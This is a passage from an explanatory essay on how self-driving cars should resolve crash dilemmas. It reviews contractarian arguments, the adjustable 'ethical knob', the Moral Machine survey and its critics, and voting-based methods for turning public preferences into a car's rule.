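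A Czech survey found no clear evidence that people become more selfish when they picture themselves in the car. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, described a car that must either run over a man who has fallen in front of a tunnel or hit the wall and kill its passenger. They asked 176 people to imagine sitting in the car and 187 to imagine voting on how all such cars should behave. Of those in the car, 73.3% would have killed the pedestrian, compared with 79.7% of the voters, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). However, with one life on each side, sacrificing the passenger would not have saved more lives, and Bonnefon and colleagues had also found little support for a sacrifice in that case.

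The gap may also be smaller in ordinary traffic, where nobody faces certain death. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of traffic and asked how a self-driving car should move. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. In an earlier version, Krügel and his co-author suggested that the social dilemma "may lessen in a context of risk". The study is more relevant to everyday driving than another crash survey would be, though it is easier to accept a small risk in a picture than in real traffic.

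### A setting for everyone

In 2017 the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller proposed a contractarian solution in which self-interest gives people a reason to want the harm-minimising rule. Bracanović quotes the main steps of their argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. If owners can choose their cars' settings, even those initially willing to sacrifice themselves will notice that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. They will switch to selfish settings too, and more people will die in traffic. Gogoll and Müller therefore want governments to make every manufacturer follow the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

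They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. In an example with invented numbers, two car owners, A and B, each have a 10-in-a-million chance of dying in a crash this year if both cars minimise harm. Switching to a self-protective setting lowers an owner's risk by 1 in a million and raises the other's by 3 in a million. The table gives A's risk first, then B's.

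| | B minimises harm | B protects B |
|---|---|---|
| **A minimises harm** | 10, 10 | 13, 9 |
| **A protects A** | 9, 13 | 12, 12 |

Whatever B does, A is safer by 1 with the self-protective setting (9 instead of 10, or 12 instead of 13). B is in the same position, so both choose it and end up at 12, although each would prefer 10. A promise will not help, because each would gain by breaking it and neither can easily inspect the other's software. They need someone to enforce the rule, much as Hobbes's people needed a sovereign. A has a selfish reason to accept a law that also binds B.

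This gives Gogoll and Müller a possible reply to the surveys. Someone who has just imagined being killed by their own car will notice that the rule moves them from 9 to 10, but may not think about the move from 12 to 10, which happens because the rule also binds everyone else. Nobody showed the respondents figures like these, though, so it is a guess that they would have changed their minds. Gogoll and Müller can therefore argue that people have reason to accept the rule, but not that people do accept it.

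Some experiments suggest that people would cooperate if they expected others to. *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?* (Blumenthal, 2021) describes an experiment in which computer scientists told participants that their peers were willing to have their cars hit a wall to spare pedestrians. More participants then chose to do the same. Verdict, a technology news site, reported on computerised experiments in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma on the road. People cooperated more when they programmed a car than when they drove it themselves, apparently because the short-term reward for selfishness was less obvious.

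These results are encouraging, but they do not quite fit the theory. In the game, A gains exactly 1 from the self-protective setting whether or not B cooperates, so a purely self-interested owner would ignore what other people do. Participants who followed their peers may have wanted to do their fair share, or they may have just copied the group. Wanting to do one's fair share is closer to Scanlon's contract than to Gauthier's.

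### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would let the passenger choose between three modes using a control in the car. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it treats all lives equally and minimises the number of deaths.

Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mostly on legal grounds. A driver who saves his own life by hitting a pedestrian can often plead necessity, a defence for people who do harm to escape a serious danger. A programmer is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence applies, and Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would excuse a programmer for making a car kill many people to save one. With a knob, the passenger makes the choice and is also the person at risk, so the defence could protect them from criminal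 punishment, although they might still have to pay compensation. Contissa and colleagues also expect people to accept the cars more readily if they can choose the rule.

Since real crashes involve probabilities, the knob can also turn continuously. Its setting gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the remainder. For each action, the car multiplies the chance of killing someone by the weight of that person's life, and it picks the action with the lower result. At a setting of 0.6, the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian (0.6 against 0.4). Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 70% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and driving on scores 0.28, so the car drives on. With equal weights it would swerve, because the scores would be 0.25 and 0.35.

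With the knob set to 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death, because it would weight the passenger's risk at 0.095 and the pedestrian's death at 0.05. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful. They want each legal system to decide how selfish a setting can be, and they would make the manufacturer liable too if the knob could be turned past that limit.

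With that limit, the knob is only partly an alternative to a mandatory setting, because society still has to agree on a maximum. If the maximum were 0.6, a car could put a pedestrian at risk to protect its passenger only when the passenger's chance of death was more than two thirds of the pedestrian's. A and B would probably both turn the knob as far as the law allowed, since each gains by protecting themselves.

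Insurance might deter owners from choosing selfish settings. Contissa and colleagues think that these settings should at least bring higher premiums, because they make injuries to other people more likely. Suppose an owner would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the selfish setting removes that risk but adds three times as much risk to other people. If the insurer charges for the added risk at the same rate, the setting costs $30, so the owner leaves it off without any law requiring it. A richer owner who would pay $50 for the same protection will switch it on. The extra premiums can compensate victims' families, but owners would still be buying safety by endangering people in front of the car.

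### Agreement between unequal parties

Gogoll and Müller's argument works best when everyone faces the same risks. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their example of three people in two cars, where an average of 1.5 people die under selfish settings and 1 dies under the mandatory setting. Those figures fit a crash in which one car holds two people, the other holds one, and only one car can escape. The mandatory setting minimises harm by sacrificing the person travelling alone. If both cars are selfish and equally likely to escape, an average of 1.5 people die. If everyone is also equally likely to be in any seat, the mandatory setting lowers each person's chance of dying from a half to a third.

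But some people nearly always drive alone. In that crash, a solo driver is certain to die under the mandatory rule, compared with an even chance under selfish settings. A person who always travels with a companion goes from an even chance of dying to none. The average risk falls, but a solo driver who knows their habits has good reason to vote against the rule. Assuming that everyone might be in any seat hides this conflict, much as a veil of ignorance would.

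The agreement between A and B fails in a similar way if A drives a heavy SUV. Suppose B's self-protective setting now raises A's risk by only 0.5, while A's setting still raises B's risk by 3. When both protect themselves, A's risk is 9.5 (10 − 1 + 0.5) and B's is 12. Making both cars minimise harm would reduce the combined risk from 21.5 to 20, but it would raise A's risk from 9.5 to 10, so A will not sign. More generally, an owner has a selfish reason to sign only if other people's settings hurt them more than their own setting helps.

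A and B can still make a deal, but a lopsided one. B's car could always minimise harm while A's car protected A in a fixed share of dilemmas. If the risks change in proportion to that share, A will insist on more than half, since at half A's risk is still 9.5. B will refuse two thirds or more, which would return B's risk to 12. Gauthier's formula picks the midpoint between those limits, about 58%, where A's risk is about 9.42 and B's is 11.75. Each is better off than with no deal and has given up the same fraction of what they could have gained, but B is about 25% more likely to die than A.

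This deal would require A's car to randomise, an idea that Bodenschatz discusses for a different reason. A car that sometimes protects its passenger and sometimes sacrifices them might suit people who accept the harm-minimising rule in principle but want some chance of survival. In a dilemma with one passenger and ten pedestrians, tossing a coin would kill 5.5 people on average instead of 1. Between A and B, the odds would also depend on how badly each car could hurt the other, so they seem to reflect bargaining power more than a moral rule.

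A pedestrian is in a worse position than B because a pedestrian has no car setting to offer in exchange. If A's car protects A, A's risk is 9 and the pedestrian's is 13. If it minimises harm, both risks are 10. A's risk would rise by 1 and A would get nothing in return, so the two could not agree on any share of dilemmas. The pedestrian could offer money, but that would mean paying drivers not to endanger people on foot. In a democracy, pedestrians could also vote for a law, but then political power, rather than A's self-interest, would protect them.

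Bracanović objects to personal settings partly because nobody can presume that a person on the pavement has agreed to die so that a passenger can live. He also rejects a mandatory harm-minimising rule because it uses the people it sacrifices merely as a means of saving others. He would prefer cars with no rule for choosing between lives. Such cars would not be programmed to sacrifice anyone, but they would still have to do something when a person steps into the road. A car that always brakes in its lane, for example, endangers whoever is in that lane.

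The best contractarian defence of pedestrians is probably Héder's point that the same people are sometimes in cars and sometimes on foot. In the game, such a person faces a risk of 9 in the car and 13 on foot if cars are self-protective, but 10 in both places if cars minimise harm. The harm-minimising rule is better for them if more than a quarter of their exposure to traffic is on foot. That would include many city residents, but not people who drive everywhere.

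Gauthier's ban on bargaining with advantages gained at other people's expense would stop A from starting at 9.5, or at 9 against the pedestrian. If the bargaining starts from 10 and 10, A has no advantage to bargain with and the harm-minimising rule survives. That is a fairer place to start, but self-interest does not explain why A should accept it. Starting there assumes that drivers may not make themselves safer by endangering other people, which is a large part of what the agreement was supposed to establish.

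## What surveys of the public have found

Self-interested road users may never agree on a rule that protects pedestrians, but researchers can also ask people which rule they think is right. The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions about crash dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported strong preferences for saving people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Later work supports the preference for larger groups. But when researchers in Britain and the US let people choose to treat everyone equally, most participants did not favour the young. A government that wants to follow its society's view therefore needs to know how much people's answers depend on how the question is asked.

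### How the Moral Machine worked

The researchers opened the site in June 2016 in English and had added nine more languages by March 2017. Participants found the site on their own rather than being chosen by the researchers. After a session, the site showed them how their choices compared with other visitors' and let them share the result on social media. It went viral, and more than 2.3 million people took part.

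Each scene showed a self-driving car whose brakes had just failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill one group of characters and spare another. Visitors clicked on one of two pictures to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one scene, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the three people in the car: a man, a woman and a boy.

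Each session had 13 scenes, with two testing each of six factors (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one that was a random mixture. In a test of age, the software put between one and five characters on each side and made everyone on one side younger than their counterpart on the other. In a test of number, both sides had the same characters, but one side had some extra ones. The software varied three other factors from scene to scene: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million scenes, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

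Because the scenes mixed several factors, Awad and colleagues could compare how much each one mattered. They measured a factor by the difference it made to a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age, the measure is:

effect = (probability that visitors spare the young group) − (probability that visitors spare the elderly group)

An effect of 0 means that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that everyone always saved the young. Visitors had to spare one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. An effect of 0.49 for age means that visitors spared the young group about 74.5% of the time and the elderly group about 25.5%. The table shows all nine effects, as Paulo and colleagues list them, converted to percentages in the same way.

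| Preference | Effect | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
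| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The order of this table, including the ranking of age above legality, reflects the experiment's design as well as public opinion. Tests of age always set younger characters against older ones and never, for example, two children against two other children. Awad and colleagues expect that adding such scenes, and giving them equal weight, would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status. The effect of number would stay the same, and the effects of legality, of being a pedestrian and of staying on course would grow. Age would then fall to about 0.25, below legality, and number would move to the top. The researchers left these scenes out because they thought including them would make the comparison unfair.

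Some of the results would make alarming policy. Visitors most often spared a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog. The researchers tested the effect of social status by comparing executives with homeless people. Bonnefon, who helped to design the site, later said that they had included status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody should blindly follow the results when programming cars.

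### Who answered

The large sample makes the estimates very precise, with a standard error of only 0.0008 for the age effect. But the estimates describe only the people who visited the site, who were not representative of any country. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues suggest that they resemble the tech-savvy people who are likely to use self-driving cars first. That would make their answers useful to a manufacturer, but the parties to a social contract also include people who will only ever encounter the cars as pedestrians.

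The researchers checked how much the imbalance mattered by reweighting the answers of American visitors to match census data on age, gender, income and education. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is fairly reassuring about the other preferences, though it assumes that people who play an online game about car crashes think like demographically similar people who don't. The answers of the 492,921 visitors who gave details about themselves are also somewhat reassuring, because no division by gender, age, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for instance, were less inclined than women to save female characters, but they still favoured them.

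Combining results from different countries is harder. The US, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied a disproportionate share of the visitors. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues say that both options are justifiable but open to criticism. The worldwide average may not matter much for a social contract, because no society has agreed to anything on a worldwide scale.

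Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and used software to group countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with historical ties to France. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for people over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people. Hölzer notes that no African cluster emerged, because few people in Africa took part.

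These contrasts can look larger than they are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers scored each country on each effect by how far it stood above or below the average. Respondents in a country with a low score for age may still choose to save the young much more often than the elderly. So the clusters are evidence that societies weigh these factors differently, but not that they would choose opposite rules.

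Some differences between countries also followed familiar patterns. Visitors from individualistic countries put more weight on saving the larger group, and those from collectivist countries put less weight on saving the young. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The researchers took these patterns as a sign that the data were reliable despite how people had come to the site. Visitors from countries with more unequal incomes also treated characters of high and low status more unequally. This should worry anyone who wants cars to follow public preferences, because an unequal society might choose a rule that made it more unequal.

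### The option to treat people equally

Respondents to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore a person's age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this limitation had created some of the preferences the experiment seemed to reveal. They recruited about 3,000 people in the US and Britain, roughly matched to the two populations by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed attention checks. They asked eight direct questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species.

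About half of the respondents had only two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The others could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". With two options, 96.1% preferred to save the children. With three, 22.2% did, while 77.3% chose equal treatment and 0.5% preferred to save the elderly. On gender, 87.7% of those with two options chose to save women, while 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment.

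Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might well have shown a racial bias, but it would not follow that the visitors wanted to share the road with cars that acted on that bias. A forced choice can reveal which way people lean even if they think the car should not consider the trait in question at all.

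In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of the third option. The other two options mention killing, but the third's "treat equally" sounds as if nobody has to die. They point out that Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have offered a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which would surely have been less popular.

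Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this problem in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the feature in question. Awad and colleagues observe that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It fell much less on gender. On lawfulness, a narrow majority (53.1%) now preferred to save people who obeyed the law. The following figures for equal treatment come from Paulo and colleagues and Bigman and Gray.

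| Question | Most popular answer with two options | Chose equal treatment, study 1 | Chose to ignore the feature, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Save children (96.1%) | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Gender | Save women (87.7%) | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Number | Save more people (99.6%) | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The last figure in the table has caused some confusion. In the second study, 81.6% of people wanted to save the larger group and 17.9% wanted the car to ignore numbers, as Paulo and colleagues report. Hölzer thinks the figures are the other way round because he relied on the table in Bigman and Gray's supplement, which Bigman confirmed to Paulo and colleagues had reversed them by mistake. The figures are one of the main pieces of evidence in a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue for saving the larger group.

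Bigman and Gray's article is also consistent with the corrected version. They say that only the result on lawfulness differed substantially from their first study, in which 60% of people chose to save the larger group even when equal treatment was an option. If four fifths of people in the later study had wanted the car to ignore numbers, that would have been another substantial difference.

A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars society should allow on the road. One car would consider only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other would also consider age, gender and status. The simpler car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. This is strong evidence against considering all three personal features together, but weaker evidence against considering age alone. Someone who wanted the car to spare children, but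 was appalled by the idea of sparing executives, would have had to choose the simpler car too.

### Could visitors have ignored age?

Awad and colleagues argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have treated people equally in practice by basing their choices on other factors, such as whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. If millions of visitors had ignored age in this way, its effect would have ranked last among the factors tested.

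The Moral Machine's average preference for saving the young does not show that nearly all visitors shared it. Suppose that 51% of visitors ignored age, and so saved the young group half of the time, while the other 49% always saved it. The young would survive in 74.5% of scenes (49% + half of 51%), and the effect would be 0.49, as the Moral Machine found. The effect would be the same if every visitor saved the young group about three-quarters of the time. The average is therefore consistent with a society in which most people want cars to ignore age, and also with one in which almost everyone gives it some weight. The difference matters to contract theorists, who want to know what people could agree on.

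The reply also contains better evidence, from Moral Machine data that the researchers had not published before. After a session, visitors could open a page with a slider for each factor. The slider for age, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the middle meant that the car should treat them equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the final positions still leaned clearly towards people over pets, larger groups, the young, and pedestrians who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common position was in the middle. Visitors also tended to put the status slider in the middle, although they had favoured high-status characters in the scenes.

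However, the site set each slider's starting position to match the visitor's earlier choices, so anyone who had saved the young and now chose equality had to contradict those choices. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people avoided doing so because they wanted to be consistent. Only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, moved the slider for at least one factor. The rest may have agreed with the starting position, or may not have bothered to change it. The pattern was much the same among the people who did move a given slider, which supports Awad and colleagues. The slider data are therefore decent evidence that many visitors wanted cars to favour the young, although the visitors had just chosen whom to kill in 13 scenes.

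### What equal treatment would mean

A car that must hit one of two people can treat them equally only in some senses. It could choose at random, giving each the same chance of survival, or it could ignore who they are. Paulo and colleagues point out that Bigman and Gray's participants may have had either idea in mind, or may have wanted to leave the decision to experts. This ambiguity is a particular problem for the question about whether to save more people or fewer. A car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half of the time, yet only 0.3% of participants said they preferred to save fewer people. Some of the 39.7% who chose equal treatment might have changed their minds if they had realized this.

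Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe what people want as impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics must not influence who dies. This excludes certain reasons, but the car still needs a rule, and impartial rules can lead to different deaths. Suppose that a woman is in the car's path and that swerving would kill a man. At least three rules would ignore gender. The car could always stay on course, which would kill the woman. It could choose at random, which would give each of them an even chance. Or it could alternate, killing the woman this time and the man in the next such crash.

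The researchers asked 102 people about these rules in dilemmas involving age, gender and status. Each person answered nine questions, one for each combination of rule and type of dilemma, and could always choose to save one particular person instead of following the rule. Participants chose the impartial option 76.1% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67.0% when it was to choose at random and 61.1% when it was to alternate. Staying on course was one of the weakest preferences in the Moral Machine, but people seem to like it as a way to avoid choosing between victims.

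Most participants favored impartiality for gender (89.5%) and for status (73.5%), where the choice was between a doctor and a homeless person. For age, only 41.2% did, and the other 58.8% preferred to save the child. These percentages are fairly rough because there were only 102 participants, but the result for age differs so much from Bigman and Gray's that sampling error is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

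The next table compares support for saving the young across these studies. The Moral Machine's figure is a share of choices. The last figure is too, because each participant in that study answered three questions about age. The others are shares of people.

| Source | What people could choose instead | Favoured the young |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Saving the elderly, in scenes that also varied other factors | About 74.5% |
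| Bigman and Gray, two options | Saving the elderly | 96.1% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | Also treating both "equally" | 22.2% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Also ignoring age when deciding whom to kill | 38.8% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Also staying on course, choosing at random or alternating | 58.8% |

Support for saving children grows as the alternative becomes more concrete. People like the idea of equality between young and old, but some like it less when they see that it means running over a child because the child happened to be in the way. Concrete cases can also make people forget a principle they would want to apply across all cases, so answers to the most concrete question don't necessarily reflect people's views best. For this reason, many legal systems do not let judges decide each case by sympathy. The two kinds of question may elicit different parts of an opinion that people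 have not yet worked out, a possibility that Awad and colleagues also mention.

### Viewpoint, medium and risk

The Moral Machine showed each crash from above, so visitors did not see it as any particular person on the road would. In experiments that change the viewpoint, people tend to protect whoever they imagine being. Those who take the passenger's place become more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian, and vice versa. People who imagined being pedestrians preferred to endanger the car's occupants rather than themselves, but they did not favor themselves over other pedestrians in the same way. The Czech survey found no clear difference between people who imagined being passengers and those who imagined being voters.

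Viewpoint matters most for the choice between passengers and pedestrians, because visitors to the Moral Machine spared pedestrians only about 55% of the time, and a small shift could reverse that majority. People have approved more of harm-minimising cars when they considered a crash from everyone's position than when they considered it from only some positions. A survey meant to find a rule for everybody has good reason to show people all of the positions, although doing so will favour harm-minimising cars.

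The medium of the survey has affected the results less. The Moral Machine showed its characters as small icons, and visitors could click a button to read descriptions of them. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among people who had read the descriptions, so the published figures may be too low if some visitors could not tell an executive from an ordinary man. Answers given on phones and computers differed slightly, but no preference was reversed. Faulhaber and colleagues' virtual-reality results also agree with the website's on the preference for saving more people.

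People may be more generous in a simulation than their answers about buying a car suggest. Lasse Bergmann and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put people in simulated driving dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves for others. Participants also considered the age of the potential victims, and were willing to drive onto the pavement if it would save more lives. But their own lives were not at risk in the simulator. Like the purchase surveys, the result shows that many people regard self-sacrifice as the right thing to do.

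Most of these surveys also stipulate that somebody will certainly die. The Moral Machine's software had symbols for injury and for an unknown outcome, but visitors could use them only in a separate part of the site where they designed their own scenes. The scenes behind the 39.61 million decisions left no uncertainty about who everyone was or what would happen to them. Awad and colleagues concede that such certainty is technologically unrealistic, and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

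Paulo and colleagues offer a partial defence of unrealistic cases. Philosophers often care less about the answer to a single case than about the contrast between two similar ones. If people would spare five pedestrians over one, but not five dogs over one pedestrian, we can learn something about their values from the contrast, even if no car will ever face either choice. This method works for comparing factors under fixed conditions, but an engineer can't use it to learn how people would trade a 2% risk of death for one person against a 30% risk of a broken leg for another, because respondents weren't asked to weigh such risks.

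Hölzer says that current self-driving systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. A car programmed to spare children might mistake a short adult for a child and steer towards an actual child. People who say the car should save the young have usually not considered what it should do when its judgement of who is young has only a 70% chance of being right.

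Krügel and Uhl's German survey largely avoids this problem, because a car can choose its position in ordinary traffic without knowing much about the people around it. Participants cared about who bore the risk as well as about minimising the chance of a collision.

These preferences could change with experience. The Moral Machine recorded opinions when hardly anyone had encountered a self-driving car. Awad and colleagues expected that opinions might change once the cars had killed identifiable people, and they saw their data as a baseline for measuring that change.

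### Which preferences are stable?

A preference has a reasonable claim to be a society's view if most people hold it across reasonable ways of asking and it is not limited to one kind of person. The preference for saving the larger group comes closest to meeting this standard. It was one of the strongest in the Moral Machine and on the sliders, and people in virtual cars acted on it. In Bigman and Gray's studies, most people still chose to save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment instead. 60% did so under the wording that most favoured equality, and 81.6% under a more neutral one. But this is a view about outcomes, and Americans who shared it were still reluctant to have a law enforce it.

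The preference for saving people over animals is probably just as secure. Bigman and Gray did not ask about it, but it had the largest effect in the Moral Machine, where visitors also expressed it using the sliders. It was weaker in the Southern cluster. Few people would dispute the rule, but the surveys did not measure how much danger people think a passenger should accept to avoid a dog.

There is also good evidence that people in Britain and the US want cars to ignore gender, and somewhat less evidence that they want cars to ignore fitness and social status. The Moral Machine gives the wrong impression about these traits, because it recorded preferences that most people reject when they can choose to treat everyone equally. Nobody has shown that this holds everywhere. The preference for saving women was strongest in the Southern cluster of countries, and the main studies with an equality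 option did not include a representative sample from any country in that cluster.

Surveys do not show consistent public support for favouring the young. Between 22% and 96% of answers favoured them, depending on the question, and the studies with lower figures were not obviously worse. A government could cite millions of decisions to justify requiring cars to spare children, or a representative survey to justify forbidding it. Support for favouring pedestrians who obey the law is nearly as doubtful. A narrow majority of Americans supported this in one study, but not in another with different wording, and respondents from countries with weaker legal institutions cared less about it.

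Cars constantly make trade-offs between passengers and pedestrians in ordinary traffic, yet public opinion is least settled on this choice. The Moral Machine found only a slight preference for pedestrians, and this was the only result that changed noticeably when the researchers reweighted the American sample. People shift towards whichever side they imagine being on, and the most common position on the slider was in the middle.

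## Turning public preferences into a rule a car can follow

A car has to choose one manoeuvre in a fraction of a second, usually in a crash that no survey covered, so it cannot act directly on survey percentages. Aggregation is any procedure that combines many people's judgements into one decision. The choice of procedure matters because the same opinions can produce different rules under different procedures, and some procedures let the majority win every dispute.

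### A voting system for crashes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system that in effect holds a public vote on each crash. They meant it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way out of a dilemma and the law does not settle the matter either. It has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences to their answers.
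3. Average all the models into one.
4. In each new dilemma, apply a voting rule to the preferences that the average model predicts.

For the first step, they used 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, called features. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as girls, female doctors and dogs. The other three record the total number of characters, whether they are in the car, and whether they are crossing legally.

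A person's model is a list of weights, one for each feature. It gives an outcome x this score:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

To keep the examples simple, let the features describe the people the car spares, so that a positive weight favours them. If someone gives every person a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.8 for a child, sparing two adults scores 1.0 and sparing one child scores 1.3. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model only predicts how likely they are to choose one outcome over another:

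probability of choosing x over z = Φ(score(x) − score(z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50%, a difference of 1 into about 84%, and a difference of 2 into about 98%. The person in the example would spare the child about 62% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make a person's answers most probable.

A car could not consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues average them in advance. For each feature:

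average weight = (voter 1's weight + voter 2's weight + … + voter N's weight) ÷ N

In a dilemma, the car scores every available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved a theorem that makes holding a vote unnecessary. They treat the average model as a population of imaginary voters whose rankings scatter randomly around the average scores. The top-scoring outcome then wins, or ties for first, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never counts extra support against an outcome. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

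The theorem covers only the imaginary voters, and real voters may disagree in ways that a single set of weights cannot reproduce. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore compared the average model's choices with the result of a vote among a random sample of the separate models. They used a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods chose the same outcome 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Averaging therefore gives nearly the same results as a Borda count, but the test did not measure how often either method would match what the actual people wanted.

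The individual models are probably the weakest part of the system. In a simulation with only ten features, 30 answers per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. Moral Machine visitors gave about 14 answers each, and many different sets of 23 weights would fit 14 answers equally well. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) had a similar problem with simulated visitors in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*. Adjusting their neural network to eight of a visitor's answers did not significantly improve its predictions for that visitor.

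Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out over a million voters. That is reasonable for random errors, but the way the site asked its questions could have biased all of those voters in the same direction. In a related project, a few dozen people connected with a food charity in Pittsburgh helped decide where donations should go. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A city could similarly ask a few hundred residents to answer 100 questions each with care.

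The average model also includes weights for gender and profession, which most people want cars to ignore when given that option. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that these features are contentious. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had described the Moral Machine's original purpose as purely descriptive, although he and two of his colleagues also proposed using the data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about this change of purpose. But people who click through dilemmas on a website have little reason to answer as carefully as they would when voting on a law.

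### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 100 voters care only about age. Seventy give youth a weight of +1 and thirty give it −1. The average is (70 − 30) ÷ 100 = +0.4, so the car saves the younger person in every case. An average of +0.01 would have the same effect, because the car only compares which outcome scores higher. If the car instead drew one voter at random for each crash, it would follow the minority's preference and save the older person 30% of the time.

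Averaging can also let a minority win every time. If 60 voters give youth a weight of −0.5 and 40 give it +1, the average is +0.1, so the 40 always get their way. In these models, a large weight means that a person's answers were consistent, which may only show that they were following a simple rule. This weakens the argument that the 40 should win because they care more.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, set this complication aside by giving every voter's list of weights the same overall length. They imagine a majority and a minority, each united in its views, and measure their disagreement by the angle between their lists of weights. At 0° the groups have the same priorities, at 90° their priorities are unrelated, and at 180° they are exactly opposed. If dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions, the minority's share of the disputed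 cases is:

(angle between the majority and the average) ÷ (angle between the majority and the minority)

For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when it disagrees most with the majority. The voters who care only about age are the extreme case.

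This assumes that people answer honestly. Suppose that 70% of voters care only about age and 30% care only about whether pedestrians are crossing legally, which puts the groups at 90°. The majority can do better by pretending to dislike law-abiding pedestrians. If its members report a weight of 0.90 on youth and −0.43 on legality, their legality weights cancel the minority's (0.7 × −0.43 is about −0.3), and the average gives weight only to youth. The minority can't improve this result by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority's preference decides every case. If the groups are nearly opposed and nearly equal in size, there may be no stable outcome.

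They also argue, less formally, that this would not require a conspiracy, because individuals who knew the average and the sizes of the groups would each have reason to exaggerate. Visitors to the Moral Machine probably had no such reason, but survey respondents would if a government announced that it would program cars from their answers.

### Giving the minority its share

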